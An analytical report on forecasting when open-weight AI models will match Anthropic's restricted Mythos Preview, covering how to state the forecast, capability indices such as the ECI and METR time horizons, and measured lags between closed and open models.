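# Is Today's Restricted Frontier AI the New Baseline? Forecasting When Open Models Will Match It

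## What is claimed, and how to state it so that it can be checked

The frontier of artificial intelligence is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. A few companies build the models at the frontier, and they mostly keep them on their own servers. Other developers follow some months behind with models that anyone can download. People have long disagreed about how many months, and the question became more pressing in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into software that the company would not offer it to the public.

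Many people replied that later models would soon pass the model, and that downloadable models would reach it within about a year. This report calls this the new-baseline claim. It is a rather loose forecast, because in its usual form it doesn't specify which ability a later model has to match or what day to count from. As a result, a person who holds the claim and a person who rejects it can both feel vindicated by the same model release in the autumn of 2026.

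### Closed, restricted and open-weight models

In practice, a language model is a fairly short program and a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and what the model can do depends on them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, but using it without the file requires going through someone who has it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file of model weights private. Customers use the model through an app or connect their own software to the developer's service, and the developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them. A restricted model is a closed model that its developer offers only to selected users. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Publishing the weights alone does not make a model fully open source. None of the sixteen notable open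 releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Nobody can take published weights back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a developer may delete its own download page, but other people will have stored the file or posted it elsewhere. The host of a closed model can fix a fault for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it. Developers of closed models can also withdraw and restore access, as Anthropic did with two of its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The day on which open weights reach some dangerous ability is therefore different from the day on which a closed service reaches it, because the ability then stays available to careful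 and careless people alike.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at attacking software came from its skill at coding and reasoning. Over a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. It allowed an attacker to crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

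Project Glasswing was meant to put this skill to defensive use. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to find and fix the flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

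According to the system card, the long technical document that Anthropic published with the model, an early version went into use inside the company on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Anthropic first held a 24-hour safety review, of a kind it had not held before. The company chose to withhold the model from the public, though the card makes clear that its own policy on dangerous models did not require this. Anthropic also judged the model's gains to be above its previous trend, a judgement that needs separate examination.

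The restriction then loosened in steps. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it launched two versions of the same new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that this general release came less than three months after the decision to restrict access. In October Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers of access to applications from security teams. There is therefore no single day on which Mythos-level ability "became public", even among closed models.

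### Two claims in one

The new-baseline claim has two parts, and they can come apart:

1. **The frontier part.** Later frontier models will exceed Mythos Preview, so that its abilities come to look like a minimum.
2. **The open-weight part.** Open-weight models will reach the abilities of Mythos Preview within about a year.

A week after the announcement, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) stated a strong form of the frontier part in *Mythos is Just the New Normal*. He described such jumps as something readers "should expect to happen constantly", every few months or a couple of times a year. Anthropic stated both parts in its announcement. It expected frontier capabilities to advance substantially over the next few months, and it warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", without giving a date.

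Evidence for the frontier part of the claim is not automatically evidence for the open-weight part, although commentators often treat them as one. If the frontier moves on quickly and open developers cannot keep up, only the frontier part is true. If progress at the frontier stalls, open developers may match Mythos Preview while it is still the best model, in which case only the open-weight part is true.

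The frontier part is the easier of the two to test because developers announce each new frontier model, usually with scores, and no one has to wait for a rival to catch up. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, it told users to expect a model "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the older one in most cases, at less than half the price. Mythos Preview's level had become a baseline in the sense that it was now normal and cheaper, but this hardly proves that the frontier had moved far beyond it. A reader who counts only the public frontier, meaning models on general release, has to look at Fable 5, whose filters block access to most of the relevant abilities.

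The open-weight part carries the larger practical consequences, since nobody can reverse the event it predicts. It also produced the widest spread of estimates.

### The early estimates

The view that open models would catch up "within a year" was already close to standard before Mythos Preview was known outside a small circle. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the leading closed models less than one year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent benchmarks. The new-baseline claim applied that general figure to one unusual model, and the people who gave estimates in the following weeks disagreed mainly about whether it was fair to do so.

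Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had doubts. His *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* put the delay between a capability's arrival inside a closed lab and its reproduction in the open at 6 to 18 months. He expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in overall ability, meaning the capacity to work reliably as an agent in all sorts of situations. He was far more optimistic about them in narrow domains such as writing and running code, because public code on sites like GitHub gives every developer material to train on. He could not tell whether Mythos Preview's hacking skill is a general or a narrow ability, since he did not know how much expert knowledge had gone into training it. His range also includes delays both shorter and longer than a year, so even if his estimate is right, it does not settle whether the new-baseline claim is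 true.

Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, reported on 4 June a tighter figure from Andrew Strait, a senior official at the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Strait thought open models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. The institute's warning was specifically about cybersecurity, where it expected open models to catch up with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 Cyber within months. The lag is counted from the date the leading model was announced, so for a model announced on 7 April it points to a match between early September and early November 2026. Counting from the day of the warning would wrongly move that window to between early November 2026 and early January 2027.

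Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School gave another early figure, 8 to 12 months, and the technology writer Ramez Naam gave about four months.

Some people, including Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, rejected the premise that there was much to catch up with. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport writes that language models had been finding and exploiting flaws for years. In 2024, GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known vulnerabilities that researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign gave it, and Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 unknown ones. On one well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport called solid incremental progress. The same scores can also be read as more alarming, since the share of tasks the model failed fell by about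 half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. But if Newport is right, the open-weight part of the claim is almost trivial, because open developers have only an ordinary step to make up.

### What a checkable forecast has to fix

**The ability.** Mythos Preview is a general model that became famous for hacking. A forecast about its overall level and a forecast about its hacking can have different answers, as Lambert's position implies. Even "hacking" is too broad, because recognising a flaw in a single page of code is a different ability from finding that page among millions of lines and then building a working attack. Anthropic was worried about the latter. Newport cites an experiment by the security researcher Stanislav Fort, in which eight cheap, existing open-weight models all found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a showpiece. But a reader who commented under Newport's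 article quoted a report by Aisle, the company involved in the experiment, which said that the testers had given each model the faulty function directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Aisle described the results as an upper bound on what the models would manage in a fully autonomous search. Mythos Preview had started from whole codebases, so the experiment doesn't show that open models had caught up with it before it was announced.

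The forecast has to name a fixed reference model, because "the frontier" changes with every release and a forecast of matching it would never come due. Mythos Preview is the obvious choice, but, as Newport noticed, Anthropic kept it private, so most outsiders could not test it. A forecaster therefore has to choose a test for which somebody with access has published a Mythos Preview score. The newer public model, Fable 5, is a bad substitute for cybersecurity, because Anthropic found that its filters stopped it from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking. An open-weight model that finished a single task would outscore Fable 5 on those tests without necessarily being more capable. General rankings have a milder form of this problem. Mozilla notes that the index it uses scores Fable 5 as customers receive it, with some requests going to the weaker model.

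**What counts as a match.** In September 2026 Mozilla ran a headline saying that open models had "caught up" on capability and price, directly above a sentence that put the best open model three points behind the closed leader. Both statements are defensible because they use different tolerances. A forecast should say in advance whether the open model must equal the reference score or may fall short by a stated margin. It should also say what help each model gets. Interconnects points out that a modern system needs a harness as well as weights, and that Anthropic has probably built its own. A harness is the software that gives the model tools and lets it act over many steps. An open-weight model may fail a test in a poor harness that it would pass in a good one. The number of attempts and the money available for each can also change the result.

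**Start date.** A forecast could count from any of three dates in 2026: 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began to use an early version; 7 April, when the model was publicly announced; or 9 June, when a model of the same class went on general release. The right choice depends on what the forecaster wants to know. The February date suits a comparison of technical progress between open and closed developers, and Lambert's estimate likewise counts from the moment a capability exists within a closed lab. The April date suits the question of how much time the Glasswing partners had for repairs. It also suits the new-baseline claim, which people made in response to the announcement. The June date is the one to use for measuring how long ordinary customers had only a closed version to use.

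**Which date counts.** The natural end point for a claim about open-weight models is the day the developer publishes the weights, because nobody can reverse that step. A developer may first offer the new model as a service, but until it publishes the weights the model is in effect closed, and the developer could still change its mind. Mozilla's rankings keep a separate category for models with "weights promised, not shipped". Some people who worry about misuse have a later date in mind, when a person with modest equipment can run such a model at home.

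With these choices made, the open-weight part of the claim could read like this:

> By 7 April 2027, some developer will have published the weights of a model that, with comparable tools and the same number of attempts, scores at least as high as Mythos Preview did on a named test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

A forecaster who used a broader test or another starting date would be making a different forecast, which could turn out false even if this one turned out true.

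### How the rules move the answer: Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a good case for testing these rules. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* introduced the model on 23 October 2026, the day the service opened. The company had made it by giving its earlier open-weight model, Kimi K3, much more post-training, the stage that follows the first large training run on text. Moonshot promised to release the weights by 4 November. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that they were on Hugging Face, the main public site for such files.

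Suppose, purely for the arithmetic, that K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview. The number of days it took is then:

| Clock starts | Stops at service launch, 23 October | Stops at weights, 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use, 24 February | 241 | 253 |
| Announcement, 7 April | 199 | 211 |
| General release of Fable 5, 9 June | 136 | 148 |

For one pair of models, the answers run from about four and a half months to more than eight. Measuring to the release of the weights rather than the service changes the answer by only twelve days, while the choice of starting date can change it by 105. That choice can decide whether a forecast is correct, as with Strait's estimate of five to seven months. If the count starts at the announcement, the range ends on 7 November and the weights arrive three days before that, so the estimate is right. If it starts at internal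 use, the weights arrive about six weeks after the range ends, and the estimate is too optimistic about open models. If it starts at the release of Fable 5, they arrive five days before the range begins, and the estimate is too pessimistic.

The hardware rule changes the answer much more. According to TechNode, K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion at a time. That design saves computation, but running the model at a useful speed still requires keeping nearly all the parameters in fast memory. Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100, a standard Nvidia chip for data centres, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone would require eighteen of them. In Interconnects, Lambert roughly guessed that a model of 8 trillion parameters would need on the order of 100 such chips, at something like $10,000 a day. He concluded that far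 fewer people could run a Mythos-sized model than could download one. Companies, governments and well-funded criminal groups can afford such sums. If the rule requires a model that a hobbyist can run on a laptop, K3.1 Pro does not count as a match.

The supposition that K3.1 Pro is a match also needs a rule for what counts as matching. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI gives K3.1 Pro 65.7%, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. K3.1 Pro therefore matches Opus 5.5 only if the rule allows a gap of 0.7 points. Either way, the result doesn't settle how K3.1 Pro compares with Mythos Preview. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, but this figure doesn't settle the comparison either. It measures how long open-weight models take to reach scores that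 closed models had reached earlier. That is a useful measure of lag in the ordinary sense, but its reference is a score on Raschka's chart, not the model that Anthropic withheld.

Few people foresaw in April that Moonshot would publish a model weaker at hacking than the one it could have published. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data so that the open release would not push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, a version without the cuts solved 90.5%, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Forecasts of what open developers can build should use the 90.5% figure, and forecasts of what anyone can download should use 81%, perhaps with some allowance for people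 who train the released model further and restore part of what Moonshot left out.

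## Putting models on one scale

A forecast about a single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is easy to check but hard to calculate. The calculation needs a record of how long open-weight models took to close earlier gaps, and hardly any benchmark stays useful long enough to provide one. The best models soon get nearly everything right, so the benchmark can no longer separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its main index because models had saturated it.

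A harder test has the opposite problem, because older models all score at the bottom. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI's first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. A benchmark is informative about a model only while the model's score is in the middle range. A closed model may rise above that range before any open-weight model reaches it, in which case the benchmark cannot measure the gap between them.

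### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used scores from many benchmarks to estimate together how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. Epoch AI publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates regularly. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took tests of different difficulty.

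The method assumes that a single number, C, describes a model's capability, and that a number on the same scale, D, describes a benchmark's difficulty. Only the difference between them affects the expected score. When C is close to D, the score rises more or less in a straight line as capability rises. When the model is far too weak for the benchmark the score stays near zero, and when it is far too strong the score stays near 100%. The logistic function is a simple smooth curve with this shape, which gives:

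> expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is one half. The remaining number, α, is the benchmark's slope. It is large when the tasks are about equally hard, so that a model that can do one can do most of them, and small when the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* has a convenient pair of benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For two models with capabilities of 140 and 150, the formula gives these scores:

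| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Model with C = 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Difference in score | 20 points | 47 points |

The models are ten units of capability apart in both columns, but their scores differ by more than twice as much on ARC-AGI. Without knowing a benchmark's slope, a reader can therefore infer little from a gap in percentage points about how far behind a model is.

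The formula also works backwards. If p is the score, then C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. Suppose that an open-weight model has taken only WeirdML and scored 39%, while a closed model has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 72%. The formula puts the open-weight model at 145.4 − 0.447/0.08, or 139.8, and the closed one at 145.4 + 0.944/0.21, or 149.9. They have no test in common, but the comparison is still possible because other models took both tests and so fixed the two difficulties. (Epoch AI would not publish a value from one score. It requires at least four that are neither very high nor very low.)

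Saturation makes highly capable models hard to tell apart on ARC-AGI. A model with a capability of 165 should score 98.4%, and a model at 170 should score 99.4%. A few faulty questions could hide that one-point difference. Between 145 and 150, the same five-unit increase in capability should raise the score by 24 percentage points.

The difficulties and slopes are not known in advance, so the fit estimates them along with the capabilities. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It started with every capability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusted them all to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. There are 255 unknowns, one for each model and two for each benchmark, so the scores outnumber them about five to one. The fit uses no release dates or figures for computing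 power, so if the resulting capabilities rise steadily over the years, that trend was not built into the method.

The scores alone can't determine where the scale begins or how large a unit is. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore fixes the values of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One ECI point is a twentieth of the distance between them, and a value such as 151.6 is meaningful only relative to other models. Epoch AI treats the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the logistic curve, and a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

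The range around each value matters at least as much for a forecast. In Epoch AI's table of models, Kimi K2.6, whose weights Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The central estimate is slightly above GPT-5, a closed model that was then more than eight months old. The interval runs from below GPT-5 to above the 158.2 of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days after K2.6. Taken alone, the interval is consistent with K2.6 having not quite reached GPT-5 or having caught up with the newest closed model.

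That reading probably overstates the uncertainty. Most recent models in the table have similarly lopsided intervals, extending about three points below the estimate and seven or eight above, which suggests that they share much of their error. If the true value for K2.6 is higher than the estimate, the true value for GPT-5.5 probably is too. The table comes from an earlier fit in which even GPT-5 had an interval. The current method gives the two anchor models no interval and gives every other model a 90% interval for its position relative to them.

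Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's value can change even if nobody has retested it. GPT-5 mini scores 142.0 in one Epoch table and 145.6 in another. This is another reason for a forecast to name a reference model instead of an ECI value. Whoever checks the forecast should take both models' values from the same fit.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has people do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve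 crosses 50%.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses a formula close to the ECI's, with the logarithm of the model's horizon in place of its capability and the logarithm of the time a human needs for the task in place of the difficulty. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of task length divides a model's odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is two and the model's horizon is four hours, the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 33% of eight-hour tasks.

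Time horizons are easier to picture than ECI points, but also easier to misread. In a note for METR (2026), one of the method's main authors warned that a time horizon is not how long a model can work by itself. A model with a four-hour horizon may finish or fail a four-hour task in ten minutes. A horizon for software also does not carry over to other work. When METR applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, it found that models had horizons of only seconds to minutes in some domains.

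The method is weakest on long tasks, which now matter most because the strongest models succeed on nearly all the short ones. Timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work. The early task set had few long tasks, and *How to game the METR plot* criticizes people for drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. It also shows how the shape of the fitted curve can distort a result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, but METR put its horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task that took two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down.

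The human times are uncertain as well. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded, ignores those who failed, and uses an estimate where nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to account for this uncertainty. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a forecaster can trust the trend more than any single horizon. However, ErnestScribbler had no data to test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

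Equal steps on METR's scale may also not be equally hard for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fits a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, using 228 tasks and 26 models. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for a model. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizons of open-weight models could rise quickly through the flat part and then appear to stall.

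METR has since extended the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Even so, the full title of the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation has limited capacity and may skip certain releases. An open-weight model may therefore reach a given horizon without METR measuring it, which complicates forecasts about open models.

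Capability estimates and time horizons agree fairly well for models that have both. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The line explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. This agreement is some evidence that the ECI measures more than skill at individual tests, though both scales lean towards tasks that a computer can mark.

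### The two Artificial Analysis indices

News reports about open models often cite the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which is much simpler. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version is a weighted average of nine tests, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. The firm runs the tests itself under the same conditions for every model. Epoch AI also uses scores from outside sources, which may have tested different models with different software.

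An average like this is useful for choosing a model today, but it is a poor way to follow progress because the firm replaces the tests as models master them. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved to version 5 on 27 October 2026, it added two tests, upgraded three and removed three others. The gap between the best closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the best open one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were about a week from release, grew from 3 points to 12, although neither model had changed. Two of the new or upgraded tests, Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, account for nearly 7 of the 12 points. Opus 5.5 leads by 25 percentage points on one, which has a weight of 15%, and by 31 on the other, which has a weight of 10%.

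A September forecast that open models would come "within five points on the Intelligence Index" would have been right under version 4.3 but wrong as soon as version 5 replaced it. Globaia, which charts AI progress, switched from the index to the ECI in November because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models, so its chart could no longer go back to 2023.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to put models released years apart on one consistent scale. It uses item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI. A harder test lowers every model's score in a weighted average, but the Progress Index assigns that test a higher difficulty, so a low score on it counts less against a model than the same score on an easier test. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts use the Progress Index for comparisons over time and the Intelligence Index for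 ranking the current leaders. A forecaster who wants to estimate a lag in months should use the Progress Index or the ECI.

### What the scales leave out

A single capability score can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. K3.1 Pro, for example, has the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but about half the leader's score on HLE-Diamond. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their capability estimates predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. They also cite an analysis of nearly the same data in which two numbers per model explained most of the variation. One was general capability, and the other, which the analyst called "Claudiness", was a talent for code combined with weak vision and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI, and it keeps a separate index for cybersecurity,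 the skill that matters most for comparisons with Mythos Preview.

The tests cover some abilities much better than others. Newsroom America reports that in one of METR's new tasks, models had to design evaluations for METR's staff to use, and the staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The indices consist mostly of tasks with checkable answers and include little work of this kind.

Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on the benchmark questions later used to test it. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models. If so, the ECI understates the gap between open and closed models. Contamination can distort the measured distances between models even when it barely affects their ranking. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a similar capability scale to track AI prices,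 then left out every benchmark with signs of contamination. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the distances changed enough to move the estimated yearly fall in prices by 0.49 log points, against a total of 0.73. Estimates of the lag also depend on distances between models, so they are exposed to the same error.

Private benchmarks, whose questions stay unpublished, are the obvious remedy for leaked questions, and 60% of version 5 of the Intelligence Index rests on tests with private questions or answers. The gap grew to 12 points, perhaps partly because open models could no longer rely on questions they had seen. That can't explain the whole change, because the new tests are also harder and one of the widest gaps is on HLE-Diamond, which is not private.

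**Effort and software.** Most recent models have a setting for how long they work on a problem before answering. On the Intelligence Index, the closed model Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, while K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scores 46. The Progress Index charts show each model at its highest-scoring effort, while Epoch AI's table gives GPT-5.5 the same value at its lowest and highest settings. Scores also depend on the harness, the software that runs the model during a test, and many of the outside scores in the ECI come from tests that did not use the same harness for every model.

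**Cost.** Opus 5.5 at maximum effort costs $10.04 per task on the Intelligence Index, ten times what it costs at low effort. GPT-6.1 Sol comes within four points of that maximum-effort score for $1.27 per task. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, so that scores give a distorted picture of what a dollar buys. Zhu found that the price of a completed task stopped falling because the amount of text reasoning models used per task rose faster than the price of text fell. The ECI leaves out price and speed, so an open-weight model that needs $100 of computing for a task counts as equal to a closed model that does it for $10.

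## Measuring how far behind open models are

Once models share a scale, an open-weight model's lag can be measured mostly by looking up dates. The lag is the time between the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high and the day the open model's developer published its weights.

Epoch AI's table of models from May 2026 allows a worked example. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model has an ECI of 151.6. The strongest closed models of the preceding months were these:

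| Release date | Closed model | ECI | At least 151.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.1 | No |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | No |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.2 | No |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 149.7 | No |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | Yes |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro was the first scored model to pass 151.6, so K2.6's measured lag was 153 days, or five months. A few models have no score, including Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google offered to subscribers from 1 August 2025. If it would have reached 151.6, the true lag was 262 days. Closed models missing from the table can only make the measured lag too short.

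The procedure shows when the closed frontier passed K2.6's level, but not that K2.6 was as good as Gemini 3 Pro, which scored almost two points higher. By these scores, no open model had caught Gemini 3 Pro as of 20 April, so it was still unknown how long its lead over open models would last.

The answers to these two questions can differ greatly. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, was 71 days behind by Raschka's count, which starts from the first closed model with its score. But TIME reported that the same model matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Both figures can be right because closed models improved only slowly after GPT-4. An open model that matched it had therefore almost caught up with the newest closed models too. The new-baseline claim is about one particular closed model, Mythos Preview, so the relevant lag is the time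 until an open model matches it, as in the GPT-4 figure. Most published lags are instead measured back from an open model, as in Raschka's count.

### Lag at release, lag today and the points gap

An open-weight model's lag grows every day until a better open-weight model replaces it. Raschka measures the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach its score. That lag was 64 days when Moonshot AI published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days on 3 December, only because 29 more days had passed. Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, had a lag of 175 days at release and 177 days on 3 December, when its weights were two days old.

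Plotted over a year, the lag today therefore has a sawtooth shape. On 19 April 2026, the best model that Epoch AI's table lists as open-weight was Kimi K2.5, at 148.2. The first closed model to reach that score was GPT-5, so open models were 255 days behind. K2.6 came out the next day and cut the lag to 153 days. A writer could therefore make open models look much further behind, or much closer, by choosing when to publish. Small errors in a score can matter almost as much. OpenAI's o3-pro scored less than a tenth of a point below K2.5, and if it had matched K2.5, the lag would have been 58 days longer.

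The points gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. On 20 April, the best closed model in the table was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7, so K2.6 trailed it by 6.1 points. The points gap grows only when a closed developer sets a new record, which does not change the lag of existing open models. Adding a far stronger restricted model to the table that day would have widened the points gap sharply, but K2.6 would still have been 153 days behind.

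Dividing the points gap by the frontier's yearly rise gives only a rough estimate of the lag in months, because it assumes a steady climb and the frontier moves in steps. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by 9.4 points in 259 days, or about 13 points a year, but more than three of those points came on 18 November alone. At the average rate, a gap of 6.1 points equals 5.6 months, while the dates give five months.

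The mismatch is larger for averages. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind. At 13 points a year, gaining eight points takes more than seven months. Epoch AI compares those eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the refits, so a model can qualify even when its best estimate is clearly lower. When they required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The lenient rule also makes it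 easier for models with few test results to qualify, because their scores are more uncertain.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI told TIME that the best open models matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores averaged seven points, with an interval from zero to 14.

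Much of the apparent fall in the lag from twelve months to three must come from the method. The October 2025 average begins in January 2023, so it includes the period that the earlier report had described as a lag of a year. The researchers drew one line for the best closed score and another for the best open-weight score, and averaged the horizontal distance between them over all score levels. They ignored differences that were not statistically significant, and they let periods of near parity pull the average down. In mid-2024, for instance, they rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the one slow case they describe, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4.

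The three-month estimate and the four-month estimate from May 2026 are not directly comparable either, because the newer study averaged the lag over days instead of score levels. It measured how far behind open models were on each day from 1 January to 28 May, so its average includes the waiting time between open releases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, runs its own tests and combines the results using the same family of methods as the ECI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older. Z.ai's own comparison placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implied a lag of at most two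 months because Opus 4.7 was two months old.

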